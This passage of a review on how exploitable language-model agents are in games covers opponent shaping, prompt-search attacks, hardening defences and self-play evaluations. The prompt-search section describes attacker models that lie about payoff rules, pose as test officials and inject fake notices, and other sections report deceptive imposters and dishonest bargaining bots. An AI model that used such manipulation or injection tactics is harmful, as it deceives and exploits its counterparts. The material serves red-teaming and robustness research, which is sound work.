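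Over these iterations, Sarkar and colleagues tracked the crewmates' win rate against an imposter trained to beat them, and the win rate of crewmates trained to beat that imposter. A large gap between the two would mean that at least one side could still gain a lot by adapting. The gap closed within a few iterations, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56 across three seeds. The imposters had learned to copy the crewmates' way of talking and to accuse somebody else.

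Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the crewmates' strategies are very robust, but the evidence supports only the claim that imposters of the same kind could not do much better. The imposters were trained in much the same way as the crewmates, so they may share the same blind spots, and the experiment didn't test deceptions that a model of this size can't come up with. The penalty for straying from ordinary language also kept the imposters from trying strange messages. The crewmates' win rate of 0.51 to 0.56 doesn't measure exploitability either, because nobody knows the value of this game. A perfect team of crewmates might win 60 percent of the time or 90 percent. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so their win rate may have stayed steady partly because of games that the discussion didn't decide.

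An earlier failure in the same project shows why the imposters had to adapt. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to say nothing during the discussion and then vote out the only player who spoke. This won nearly every game in the first iteration, before the imposter had adjusted. An imposter that knew about the trick could beat it by staying silent too. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such conventions by keeping one crewmate frozen on an older policy, so the others could not count on everyone following the same private rule.

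### When the target keeps learning

A frozen target can't change its policy in response to an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a Go program during attacks as one possible defence. But learning during an attack creates a different weakness, because an opponent can influence what the target learns.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduced ShapeLLM, a method for training one agent, the shaper, to steer another agent's learning. The two play five episodes of 20 rounds each. The other agent updates its weights after every episode to increase its own payoff, treating the shaper as a fixed part of the game. The shaper updates only after all five episodes, and its reward is its total payoff across them. It can therefore gain by giving up points early if that teaches the other agent to play in a way that earns the shaper more later.

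In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and each earned 1 per round. A shaper earned 3.96, and the agent it had shaped earned 0.10, although that agent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a steady level that kept the other agent cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

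The result in matching pennies was even more extreme. Two ordinary learners stayed close to equilibrium and averaged about 0, but when a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper scored 0.99 and the learner −0.99. The shaper's wins were split equally between rounds where both players chose heads and rounds where both chose tails, so the learner was still choosing heads about half the time. A tester who looked only at the learner's overall frequencies would have measured its exploitability as zero, even though it was losing nearly every round. The shaper did just as well when the other agent started out close to 50–50, so low exploitability before learning begins does not protect an agent once it starts learning.

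These experiments used a 2-billion-parameter model and single-token moves, so they don't show how shaping would work through conversation. Some of the shaper's advantage could have come from extra information, since its prompt included a running count of past outcomes while the other agent saw only the previous round. The researchers tested this by giving an ordinary learner a similar summary, which wasn't enough to produce the same effect.

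The exploitability of a frozen policy doesn't include this kind of loss, because here the policy changes during the games. A developer whose agent trains on its own conversations would need to test the learning procedure as well as the current weights, by training an exploiter over many rounds of updates and adding up the agent's losses.

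## Searching for prompts that beat an agent

Training an exploiter requires a model whose weights the tester can adjust. Prompt search changes only the opponent's instructions, so the opponent can be any model that accepts a prompt, including commercial models with private weights. In *Profit is the Red Team* (March 2026), Wang and colleagues used prompt search to look for weaknesses in six frozen language models that played four economic games.

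### The search loop

The method adapts Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an earlier technique for finding prompts that make a model break its safety rules. In that technique a second language model judges how well each prompt worked. Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with the attacker's profit:

1. Start with a pool of prompts for the attacker.
2. Write several variants of each prompt in the pool.
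3. Have the attacker play a batch of games against the frozen target under each variant, and average its profit.
4. Make the most profitable variants the new pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and return the most profitable prompt in the final pool.

The attacker was always GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The pool held four prompts, and each round produced three variants of each, so five rounds tried at most 60 prompts. With so few prompts, most of the ideas have to come from GPT-5.2's prior knowledge of bargaining and deception. The published loop also drops every parent prompt, even one that earned more than all its variants, so the final attacker can be worse than an earlier one.

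Because the loop selects only for profit, prompts that encourage lying survive if lying increases profit. The winning prompt was then tested in 20 new games, which avoids selection bias.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a related search for games with fixed moves. A language model reads the rules, and often the opponents' source code, and writes a program intended to beat those opponents. A language agent has no such readable source code, so a tester has to learn about it by playing against it.

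### The ultimatum game

In each of the four games, two players take turns, up to ten turns in total. On each turn a player may send any message and make a formal move, such as an offer. In the ultimatum game they divide 100 points. Each has a private cost of 30, called a reservation value, which comes off whatever share it receives. If they don't agree, both get 0. When the attacker's share is x,

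attacker's surplus = x − 30

target's surplus = (100 − x) − 30 = 70 − x

The two players' surpluses always add up to 40, so an even split gives each a surplus of 20. If the attacker takes more than 70, the target's surplus is negative, and the target would have done better to refuse.

The baseline attacker was GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt that explained the game and told it to maximise its payoff. The table gives average surplus per game:

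| Target | Attacker, before search | Attacker, after search | Target, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before the search, every target looked like a competent bargainer and got close to an even split. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-best result against the baseline attacker but the worst against the optimized one, where it accepted 5 points out of 100 in every game. It lost 25 points by accepting and would have lost nothing by refusing.

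GPT-5.2 seems to be the only target that refused some deals. For the other five, the last two columns add up to exactly 40, as they must if every game ends in a deal. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26. If the two columns describe the same 20 games (they come from separate tables), GPT-5.2 accepted a deal in 13 of them (26/40 = 65 percent). In those 13 games the attacker's surplus averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2's about −20, so the average deal gave the attacker about 90 points and GPT-5.2 about 10.

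Ranking the targets by the attacker's surplus alone would give the wrong order. The attacker earned slightly less from GPT-5.2 than from Kimi-K2, but GPT-5.2 lost more than five times as much as Kimi-K2. Kimi-K2 accepted every deal, at an average split of about 72 to 28. GPT-5.2 often walked away, which left the attacker with no profit, but the deals it did accept had terrible terms.

The printed confidence intervals seem to be mislabelled. Wang and colleagues present them as intervals for the increase in the attacker's surplus, but they look like intervals for the surplus after the search. For GPT-OSS-120B, the increase is 44.5, but the interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0. For GPT-5.2, the increase is 18.85, but the interval runs from 25.28 to 52.92, which is centred on 39.1. Recentring GPT-5.2's interval on 18.85 gives an increase of roughly 5 to 33, or a slightly wider range if the baseline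 games varied too. The search clearly found prompts that raise the surplus, but 20 games are too few to estimate the increase precisely. The width of GPT-5.2's interval also supports the estimate of 13 deals, since 13 games at about 60 and 7 at zero would give almost exactly that width.

### The other three games

In the first-price auction, both players value an item at 30, and the higher bidder wins it and pays its own bid. In the trading game, a buyer who values a service at 80 bargains with a seller whose cost is 40. In the public project game, two players each gain 70 if their contributions add up to at least 100, and otherwise get their money back. The table gives the attacker's average surplus before and after the search for two of the targets:

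| Game | Against GPT-OSS-120B | Against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 20.5 → 65.0 | 20.25 → 39.1 |
| Auction | 12.2 → 29.15 | 7.62 → 16.8 |
| Trade | 29.1 → 60.26 | 17.85 → 36.75 |
| Public project | 14.5 → 70.0 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

Against GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker contributed nothing to the public project in any game. GPT-OSS-120B paid the full cost of 100, though the project was worth only 70 to it. In the trading game, the attacker was the buyer. Assuming every game ended in a sale, its surplus of 60.26 implies that it paid an average of about 20 for a service that cost GPT-OSS-120B 40 to provide.

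To average 29.15 in the auction, the attacker must have won nearly every time and paid almost nothing. The target lost no money by bidding so low, but it missed a profit it could have made by bidding a little more. GPT-5.2 resisted the attacker better than GPT-OSS-120B did in all four games, but the attacker still roughly doubled its profit against GPT-5.2.

### What the winning attackers wrote

Wang and colleagues grouped the attackers' messages by the words they contained and had a language model label the groups. Some messages used ordinary bargaining tactics, such as opening with an extreme offer, pressing for a quick decision, claiming a limit on what the attacker could pay, or asking for the other side's lowest acceptable price. In the auction, some attackers proposed that both players keep their bids low, but then bid higher themselves than they had implied.

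In other prompts, attackers lied about the game itself by misstating how the software calculated payoffs, inventing penalties for further haggling, or posing as an official in charge of the test.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) studied language models that bargained over several issues at once, and found that the opening offers largely determined the final deals. The models could work out what the other side wanted, but they didn't reliably use this to get better terms. Extreme opening offers therefore probably work for a reason that has little to do with deception.

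Wang and colleagues conclude that their attackers did not rely mainly on prompt injection, but their own examples make this hard to accept. In about half of the 21 groups, the attacker poses as an official source or supplies fake instructions, and several groups have "injection" or "hijack" in their names. The groups don't show how much profit each tactic earned, so it isn't clear how much GPT-OSS-120B lost by bargaining badly and how much by obeying notices it should have ignored. A second search that excluded fake notices would have separated these losses.

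### Adding rules to the target's prompt

Wang and colleagues also used the losing games to build a defence. They kept the games in which the target ended with a negative surplus or, in the auction, those in which the attacker earned at least 25. They gave the transcripts to the target model, which wrote a short list of notes on its recurring mistakes. The researchers put the notes at the top of the target's prompt and changed nothing else.

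Against the same attacker, the targets' average surplus in the ultimatum game rose from between −25 and −2.4 to between 1.55 and 9.3. In the auction, the attacker no longer earned 25 or more in any game.

These figures show that the targets mostly stopped accepting losing deals, not that they bargain well. A player who refuses everything gets 0, and an even split is worth 20. Qwen3-32B seems to have earned exactly 5 in every game after hardening, because the interval for its improvement has zero width. That means a 65 to 35 split, which gives the attacker 35 of the 40 points at stake.

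The bigger question is whether the new prompt holds up when the attacker can adapt to it. After KataGo's developers patched it against the ring attack, the exploiter needed only further training to start winning again. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence from new searches that their hardened targets still did well in most settings, although a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair. They give no figures, so the evidence is weak. Research on prompt injection is a reason for caution, since *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that every type of defence it tested looked weaker against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones.

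A developer could prevent the worst losses without relying on the model, by having software reject any deal that gives the target less than 30. No attacker could then push the target's surplus below 0, though it could still take nearly all of the 40 points. No number of failed attacks can guarantee such a limit.

Developers can also search for better prompts for the target. Fernandes, Fehring and Eimer (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, repeatedly revised an agent's prompts based on its results in simple simulated tasks. On one task, the success rate rose from 0 to as much as 72.5 percent with no change to the model's weights. Some of the gain may have come from splitting the agent into one part that described the scene and another that chose the action. In bargaining, a developer could alternate between searching for a better attacker and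 a better target, then measure the final target's exploitability with a new attacker.

### Training the target to resist

A developer who controls the weights can train the target instead. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents that act on someone's behalf, for example in a rental negotiation, to complete the task without revealing private facts such as the client's budget.

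During training, the agent writes a reply, and a second model that has seen only the conversation tries to infer the private facts. A judge model then scores two things. Leakage, L, is the share of the private facts that the second model recovered, with more damaging facts counting for more. Utility, U, is how far the reply advances the client's task. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is

R = U − 0.5 × L

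A reply that fully does its job but reveals half of the private facts by weight scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that says nothing can't get a high score, because U would be low.

The table compares average leakage with no defence, with a prompt that asked the model to reason about loyalty, and with training:

| Model | No defence | Prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% |
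| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% |

Training also made all three models' replies more useful. The prompt helped Llama a good deal but did not help Marin. It made little difference on two much stronger commercial models. GPT-5.5's leakage fell from 19.3 to 16.3 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 11.3 to 12.5 percent.

Prompting worked better than training on one test, in which Huang and colleagues gave the models fabricated evidence, such as false endorsements, and counted how often they still made the right decision. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 53.7 to 65.7 percent, but the prompt alone raised it to 73.2 percent.

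The second model did not learn during training, so the agents might have adapted to its habits. Huang and colleagues checked this by replacing it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which the agents had not trained against. Qwen3-4B kept 86.5 percent of its reduction in leakage and Llama kept 82.5 percent. This is good evidence that the training generalised, but Claude Haiku did not adapt to the trained agents either.

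Leakage is only one source of loss. In the ultimatum game, an attacker who learns that the target's reservation value is 30 can offer 31 and keep 39 of the 40 points. Keeping that value secret would help a careful target but not GPT-OSS-120B, which accepted an offer of 5.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar gain against opponents that didn't adapt. Its buyer bargained with sellers prompted to beg, insult or refuse to budge. Training raised the buyer's average reward from −0.017 to 0.695 against the begging seller, and from −0.369 to 0.117 against the stubborn one. Nobody optimized these prompts against the trained buyer, so the results don't measure how much its worst opponent would earn.

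In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained buyers and sellers to maximise their financial gain. The agents got better deals but became more dishonest. Huang and colleagues looked for the same effect in agents they rewarded for discretion and usefulness rather than profit. They found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1 percent of the sampled replies, at similar rates before and after training. The choice of reward may explain the difference, although the tasks differed too.

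### Prompt search compared with a trained exploiter

Wang and colleagues and Piche and colleagues both attacked GPT-OSS-120B, using different methods in different games. Both attacks produced an opponent that made false claims about the rules, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted them. Together, these results are more convincing than either one alone, because two different methods are unlikely to find the same weakness by accident. The two studies can't show which method gets closer to the best response, because the games and payoffs differ.

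| | Prompt search (Wang and colleagues) | Trained exploiter (Piche and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The opponent's instructions | The opponent's weights |
| Opponent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Access to the opponent's weights | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Access to the target | Its replies | Its replies |
| Size of the search | At most 60 prompts | About 3,200 games before it began to profit |
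| Main cost | Fees for using the models | About 56 hours on an H100 chip, plus fees if the target is a commercial model |

The 3,200 games come from 50 training steps of 64 games each. The search would need 1,200 games if each of the 60 prompts played 20.

More importantly, search can use the strongest model available as the opponent, while training usually has to use a smaller one. But search can only find exploits that an instruction can describe and that the model proposes. If a target gives in slightly more often to certain phrases with unrelated meanings, reinforcement learning could raise the probability of each phrase, but a model that writes instructions would probably never find the pattern.

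*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt search with reinforcement learning on six ordinary tasks, including mathematics and answering questions from documents. Prompt search raised a small model's average score by 9.6 points with about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per task. Reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7 points with 24,000 runs, although it beat prompt search on one set of competition mathematics problems. Prompt search may be less efficient against an opponent, because Agrawal and colleagues had a language model read each transcript and work out what went wrong, while only the profit guides the search in Wang and colleagues' loop.

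The way a search chooses which prompts to keep also affects how much it gains. On four of the tasks, Agrawal and colleagues tried a version that kept only the top four prompts, as Wang and colleagues do, and it gained 5.1 points. A version that kept any prompt with the best score on at least one question gained 12.4 points. The top-four version gained less because its prompts tended to be minor variations on one idea. A tester could adapt the second method to bargaining by varying the private values from game to game and keeping the prompt that earned the most under each set of values.

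Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the search to look for instructions that made a model fail but left the task intact. The winning version added a few irrelevant facts, and GPT-5 Mini's success rate on a set of competition problems fell from 76 to 10 percent. An opponent in a game can't rewrite the target's instructions, but the result shows that search can find weaknesses that a person thinking about strategy probably wouldn't look for.

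Prompt search depends heavily on the model that writes the prompts. *Agents of Change* (2025) used a similar loop to improve players in a strategy board game, and the gains varied widely between the three models it tried. The game's randomness also made it hard for the system to detect whether a new prompt had helped. A search against a strong target has the same problem when it tests each prompt in only a few games.

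A tester who has the resources for both methods can run the search first and give the winning prompt to the exploiter as its starting instructions, so that the smaller model doesn't have to find the tactic on its own.

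## What self-play on word and board games guarantees

Exploiters and prompt searches look for an agent's weaknesses after training. In self-play, the agent faces an opponent of its own strength from the first game, and many developers hope that it will find and repair its weaknesses during training. A mathematical argument supports this hope for two-player zero-sum games, but it depends on five premises, and language models trained on word and board games meet only some of them.

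### The argument for self-play

The argument's premises are:

1. The game has two players.
2. The payoffs are zero-sum.
3. Each update moves the agent toward a best response to its opponent, or keeps its regret low. Regret here is measured against the best single policy, chosen in hindsight.
4. The finished agent is an average of all the versions that played during training, or a penalty during training (called regularisation) keeps the versions from going round in circles.
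5. Training tries every relevant move often enough to learn what it is worth.

If all five conditions hold, the trained agent is close to a Nash equilibrium and its exploitability is close to zero, even though it never played most of its possible opponents in training.

The step from low regret to low exploitability takes only a few lines. Suppose the players use policies π_t and σ_t in game t, and let π̄ and σ̄ be the averages of those policies over T games. The players' average regrets are

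R₁ = [max over π of u(π, σ̄)] − (1/T) Σ u(π_t, σ_t)

R₂ = (1/T) Σ u(π_t, σ_t) − [min over σ of u(π̄, σ)]

Adding the two removes the sums and leaves the NashConv of the average policies:

R₁ + R₂ = [max over π of u(π, σ̄)] − [min over σ of u(π̄, σ)] = e(π̄) + e(σ̄)

If both average regrets are below 0.01, neither average policy can have an exploitability above 0.02.

The sums cancel because the game is zero-sum. The argument fails with a third player, even if the payoffs still add up to zero, because two opponents' moves can be correlated, and separate averages of their policies then don't describe what the agent faced. The maximum and minimum cover every legal policy, so regret has to account for moves neither player ever made. The result applies only to the average policies, and the last version of each player may be much worse. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reevaluating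 Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that plain self-play can end in a maximally exploitable policy.

### Cycling in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player is a best response to the version before it. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Every version has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. But a developer who tests each version only against the previous one would see what looks like steady progress, because each version beats its predecessor in every game.

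The developer could keep three successive versions and pick one at random before each game. That mixture has an exploitability of 0, but only because every win is worth the same. If rock earned 2 instead of 1 for beating scissors, the versions would cycle in the same order, but an equilibrium player would choose paper half the time and the other moves a quarter each, and the even mixture would have an exploitability of 1/3. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, solves this by making each new version a best response to the average of all earlier versions. The exploitability of that average converges to zero, but this can take many rounds, and in a large game each round requires training a new agent.

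Reinforcement learning usually makes small adjustments instead of jumping to a best response, but small adjustments can cycle too. Regularisation can prevent this. Rudolph and colleagues describe a method called magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which chooses the next policy as

π_(t+1) = the π that maximises E[q(a)] − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_t)

Here q(a) is the average payoff of move a against the current opponent, and KL measures how different two policies are. The first term raises the payoff. The second pulls the policy toward a fixed policy ρ, called the magnet, which usually gives every move the same probability. The third limits how far the policy can move in one update.

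The table shows four self-play updates for the lopsided player from the first section, who starts out playing rock 50 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 20 percent. Both columns use η = 1. The left column has no magnet (α = 0), and the right column has α = 1.

| Updates | Without the magnet | Exploitability | With the magnet | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.30 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.30 |
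| 1 | 44 / 40 / 16 | 0.28 | 39 / 37 / 24 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 34 / 51 / 15 | 0.19 | 34 / 38 / 28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 23 / 60 / 17 | 0.37 | 32 / 37 / 31 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 14 / 62 / 24 | 0.47 | 32 / 35 / 33 | 0.03 |

Without the magnet, the player shifts from rock to paper and then starts shifting to scissors, and the swings get wider. The product of the three probabilities, which is largest for an even mixture, shrinks with every update, from 0.030 to 0.021 in the table, so the player never settles. With the magnet, it settles at the equilibrium. In games whose equilibrium isn't an even mixture, the magnet pulls the player slightly away from the equilibrium, so a developer has to weaken the magnet over time or accept some exploitability.

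### The ICLR 2026 re-evaluation

Many researchers believed that ordinary policy-gradient methods, which include most methods for training language models, could not reach low exploitability in games with hidden information. They built more elaborate algorithms instead. Rudolph and colleagues tested this belief in an ICLR 2026 paper by computing exact exploitability in much larger games than earlier work had.

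One game was Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and of Hex on a 3-by-3 board, in which players can't see each other's pieces. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, but the researchers' software calculates an exact best response in roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

They compared seven algorithms. NFSP is based on fictitious play and ESCHER on counterfactual regret minimization. PSRO repeatedly trains a best response to the best mixture of its earlier agents. R-NaD is a more specialised regularised method, and MMD, PPO and PPG are generic policy-gradient methods. For every combination of game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds to prevent selection bias. The total was 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750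 evaluation runs.

The generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal to one another. None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed them, though NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases. PSRO did badly in most of the games, but some of its runs found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex. ESCHER was never competitive. Direct matches gave a similar ranking. In Liar's Dice, for example, PPO won an average of 0.09 per game from NFSP, 0.32 from ESCHER and 0.49 from PSRO.

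Four of the five games resemble one another, and the researchers tested only one algorithm from each older family, though PSRO alone has dozens of variants. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, when the algorithms were probably still improving. They tuned all the algorithms themselves and expected the generic methods to win, but published every run. The results are strong evidence that policy gradients can produce agents that are hard to exploit in games of this size, and weaker evidence that they are the best choice in general.

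All three generic methods used a setting from earlier work on MMD that rewards randomness more than is usual when training a single agent, so their results are not evidence that self-play works without regularisation.

### What changes with a language model

Language models most clearly break the premise that the agent tries every relevant move. In Liar's Dice, a new agent with an even magnet, which pulls it toward giving every move the same probability, keeps trying every legal bid. A language model starts from human text and mostly writes what a person might plausibly write. An even magnet would not help, because a policy that gives every token the same probability writes gibberish. Projects such as the *Among Us* one instead pull the policy toward the original language model, which keeps unusual messages rare.

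Like exploiter training, self-play can only strengthen tricks that the model already tries sometimes. *SPIRAL*'s training run had 400 steps with 128 samples each. If every sample was a complete game, and the average game length never exceeded the 9.55 moves measured at the end, the model made fewer than 490,000 moves. In a game with free-text messages, a trick that the model writes once in 10 million messages would probably never appear in a run of that length. Because the opponent is the same model, the agent would not learn to defend against the trick either.

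The problem is smaller in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, where the software matches the model's text to one of a few possible moves. But even in tic-tac-toe, a model that nearly always opens in the centre gets little practice against other openings.

Language-agent projects usually don't average their versions either. To play the average as the theory requires, a developer would have to store many versions of the model, pick one at random before each game and use it until the game ends. The projects described below test a single version. Some also lack the regularisation that could replace averaging. *SPIRAL*, for example, limits the size of each update, but its published settings have both KL coefficients at zero and list no reward for randomness.

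Self-play updates can fail to move the model toward a best response. When Liu and colleagues trained without subtracting the average reward for each seat, the model gradually stopped reasoning before its moves, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35 to 12 percent.

Two-player games with a winner and a loser meet the remaining premises, but not every game in these projects is naturally like that. In *SPIRAL*'s negotiation game, players trade resources they value differently, so both can gain. The software makes the game zero-sum by rewarding only the winner. An agent trained this way learns to finish ahead of its opponent, which isn't always the way to get the most for itself.

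### Four systems and their opponents

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPAG, one of the earliest of these systems, which uses a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without realising. The defender tries to work out the word and gets one chance to announce it. If neither succeeds within the turn limit, the game is a draw. The models first imitated games played by GPT-4, then played copies of themselves on about 50,000 words for three rounds, learning only from the winner's messages.

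In *MARSHAL* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Yuan, Xu and colleagues trained a model on two competitive games and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Their method gives each turn credit for the rewards that follow it and subtracts the average for that seat. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) describe the fourth system, SCO-PAL, in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*. It estimates the value of each move as the share of games won after the model made that move in that position, then trains the model to prefer moves that won more than half the time.

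| System | Models | Training games | Opponents in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAG | LLaMA-2-7B, Baichuan-2-13B | Adversarial Taboo | GPT-4, its own earlier and later versions |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base and others | Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, Simple Negotiation | Gemini 2.0 Flash, agents trained on other games |
| MARSHAL | Qwen3-4B | Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, Mini Hanabi | Search programs, equilibrium players |
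| SCO-PAL | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Breakthrough, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice, Nim | Random play, a search program, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |

None of the four main evaluations includes an exploiter trained against the finished agent.

### Win rates against other language models

Cheng and colleagues tested SPAG on 168 everyday words, playing each word once as the attacker and once as the defender. The win rate against GPT-4 rose with every round of self-play. GPT-4 was a familiar opponent, because the models had started by imitating its games on 30,000 words. The win rate also excludes games in which a player broke the rules, so a trick that makes the agent break them would not affect it.

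The table shows the percentage of games that each of three versions of Qwen3-4B won against Gemini 2.0 Flash in Liu and colleagues' tests. *SPIRAL* started from the base model, which hasn't learned to follow instructions, and trained it on only the first three games.

| Game | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Base model after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
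| Kuhn poker | 21.5 | 48.5 | 53.9 |
| Simple Negotiation | 15.6 | 46.2 | 33.2 |
| Snake | 7.8 | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| Pig Dice | 0.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Average | 18.7 | 57.6 | 59.5 |

Self-play more than tripled the base model's average, but the instruction-tuned model did nearly as well without self-play and was much better at negotiation. The base model had also done worse than random play in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to read the rules and answer in the right format. The jump in Pig Dice, which the model never trained on, supports this explanation. The appendix reports much higher win rates against the same opponent after 400 steps, such as 83.3 percent in tic-tac-toe. Most of those percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, however, so they probably come from very few games.

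SCO-PAL's average win rate against GPT-4 rose from 28.4 to 54.8 percent, but it still won only 37 percent of their Nim games. In Kuhn poker it won 35 percent against random play, slightly less than before training. Its average win rate against the four opponents was 50.1 percent, 6.6 percentage points above the best of the three baselines. Zhang and colleagues report an increase of about 30 percent over the baselines. Compared with the baselines' average, the increase is 28 percent.

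### Self-play or a fixed opponent

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Training against random play made the model collapse. Against two fixed language models, Mistral Small 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, it learned at first and then stopped improving. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised the base model's average on the eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 43.4 percent, while training against Gemini lowered it to 33.4 percent and training against Mistral lowered it to 29.6 percent.

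The model that trained against Gemini won none of its games against Gemini after 16 steps, 37.5 percent after 128 and 62.5 percent after 384. The self-play model won between 50.9 and 52.3 percent of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the first model learned to exploit its fixed opponent and the self-play model kept learning. The first interpretation is reasonable, though some of the rise may come from learning the game. The second doesn't follow, because a model that had stopped learning would also win half its games against its earlier self.

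By this reading, the model that trained against Gemini was an exploiter. Freezing the self-play model and training a copy of the base model against it would have tested the self-play model in the same way. Each of Liu and colleagues' runs with a model of this size took about 25 hours on eight H100 chips, so the test would have needed about as much compute as one more run.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage for self-play when they compared it with training against a wider range of opponents. These were random play and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which chooses moves by simulating how the game might continue, at six strengths from 5 to 1,000 simulations per move. Agents trained by self-play had the highest average win rate against the four test opponents. The researchers' explanation is that uneven games repeat the same few winning lines, so the agent sees fewer different moves.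 Self-play also produced the widest variety of moves in their data, which fits the premise about coverage, but having more variety than a few alternatives is far from trying every relevant move.

They also ran three rounds of self-play, each against earlier versions of the agent. The win rate rose in the first two rounds and fell slightly in the third. They attribute the drop to overfitting, but cycling could produce the same pattern, and win rates against four fixed opponents can't distinguish the two.

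### Equilibrium players and search programs

MARSHAL's opponents were stronger in principle. Yuan and colleagues tested their model over 1,000 games against MCTS or an equilibrium player, depending on the game. The model improved by 28.7 percent in Leduc poker, which it had not trained on. In Hanabi they scored how well the model played with copies of itself, so its 22.9 percent improvement on a harder version of that game doesn't measure resistance to an opponent.

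Testing against an equilibrium player can miss large weaknesses in poker, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an agent acts first in Kuhn poker and follows one of the game's equilibrium policies, except that it bets every jack instead of a third of them. Against an equilibrium player it loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, the same as a perfect player would in that seat, because the opponent calls with the queen just often enough to make betting and checking a jack equally good. A best responder would always call with the queen and win 5/18 per hand on average. The agent's exploitability in that seat is therefore 4/18, or about 0.22, but a test against the equilibrium player would measure it as zero.

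A search program can reveal far more exploitability. Zhang and colleagues tested SCO-PAL against MCTS with 1,000 simulations per move, playing 100 games of each type and alternating who went first. SCO-PAL lost every game of Connect Four and Nim, so its measured exploitability in those games was the maximum, 1, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. It scored 10.1 percent in tic-tac-toe, counting draws as half a win, which gives a lower bound of about 0.8 on its exploitability in a game that a careful player can always draw.

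MCTS beat this agent without being designed to do so. These results are therefore the closest the four projects come to measuring exploitability, and they show that self-play left the agent highly exploitable in three simple games. Zhang and colleagues also report that the agent's regret in Nim fell by about a third, from 0.056 to 0.038, and describe this as progress toward equilibrium. But an agent with low average regret can still lose every game if a single bad move is enough to lose each one.

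### Which claims rest on measured exploitability

Only Rudolph and colleagues' self-play results in this section are based on exact exploitability, and their agents were small neural networks choosing from short lists of moves. The claims that the language agents play well are based on win rates against a few opponents that did not adapt.

The headline results for SPAG, SPIRAL and MARSHAL are mostly about reasoning. SPAG raised LLaMA-2-7B's average over eight general tests from 49.2 to 52.6, and MARSHAL improved the accuracy of teams of language models by an average of 3.5 percent. Such gains are little evidence of robustness, because performance on general tests and performance against an opponent can change separately. SCO-PAL improved a great deal against GPT-4, but its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose only from 70.54 to 70.65 percent. Cheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues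 did not claim that self-play made their agents hard to exploit.

Some evidence suggests that the inference is unsafe. Models overfitted when trained by self-play on a competitive version of the bargaining game Deal or No Deal, and one entrant in the MindGames competition for language agents abandoned self-play.

Three of the four systems trained on Kuhn poker, where calculating exploitability exactly takes little compute. It needs 12,000 prompts, about 2 percent of the moves in a training run the size of *SPIRAL*'s. Tic-tac-toe has about 4,500 positions in which a player can still move, so sampling each one 100 times would take roughly as many moves as the whole training run, if the prompt shows only the current board. In Adversarial Taboo the moves are free text, and a tester would have to train an exploiter.

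## Tests against unfamiliar agents and people

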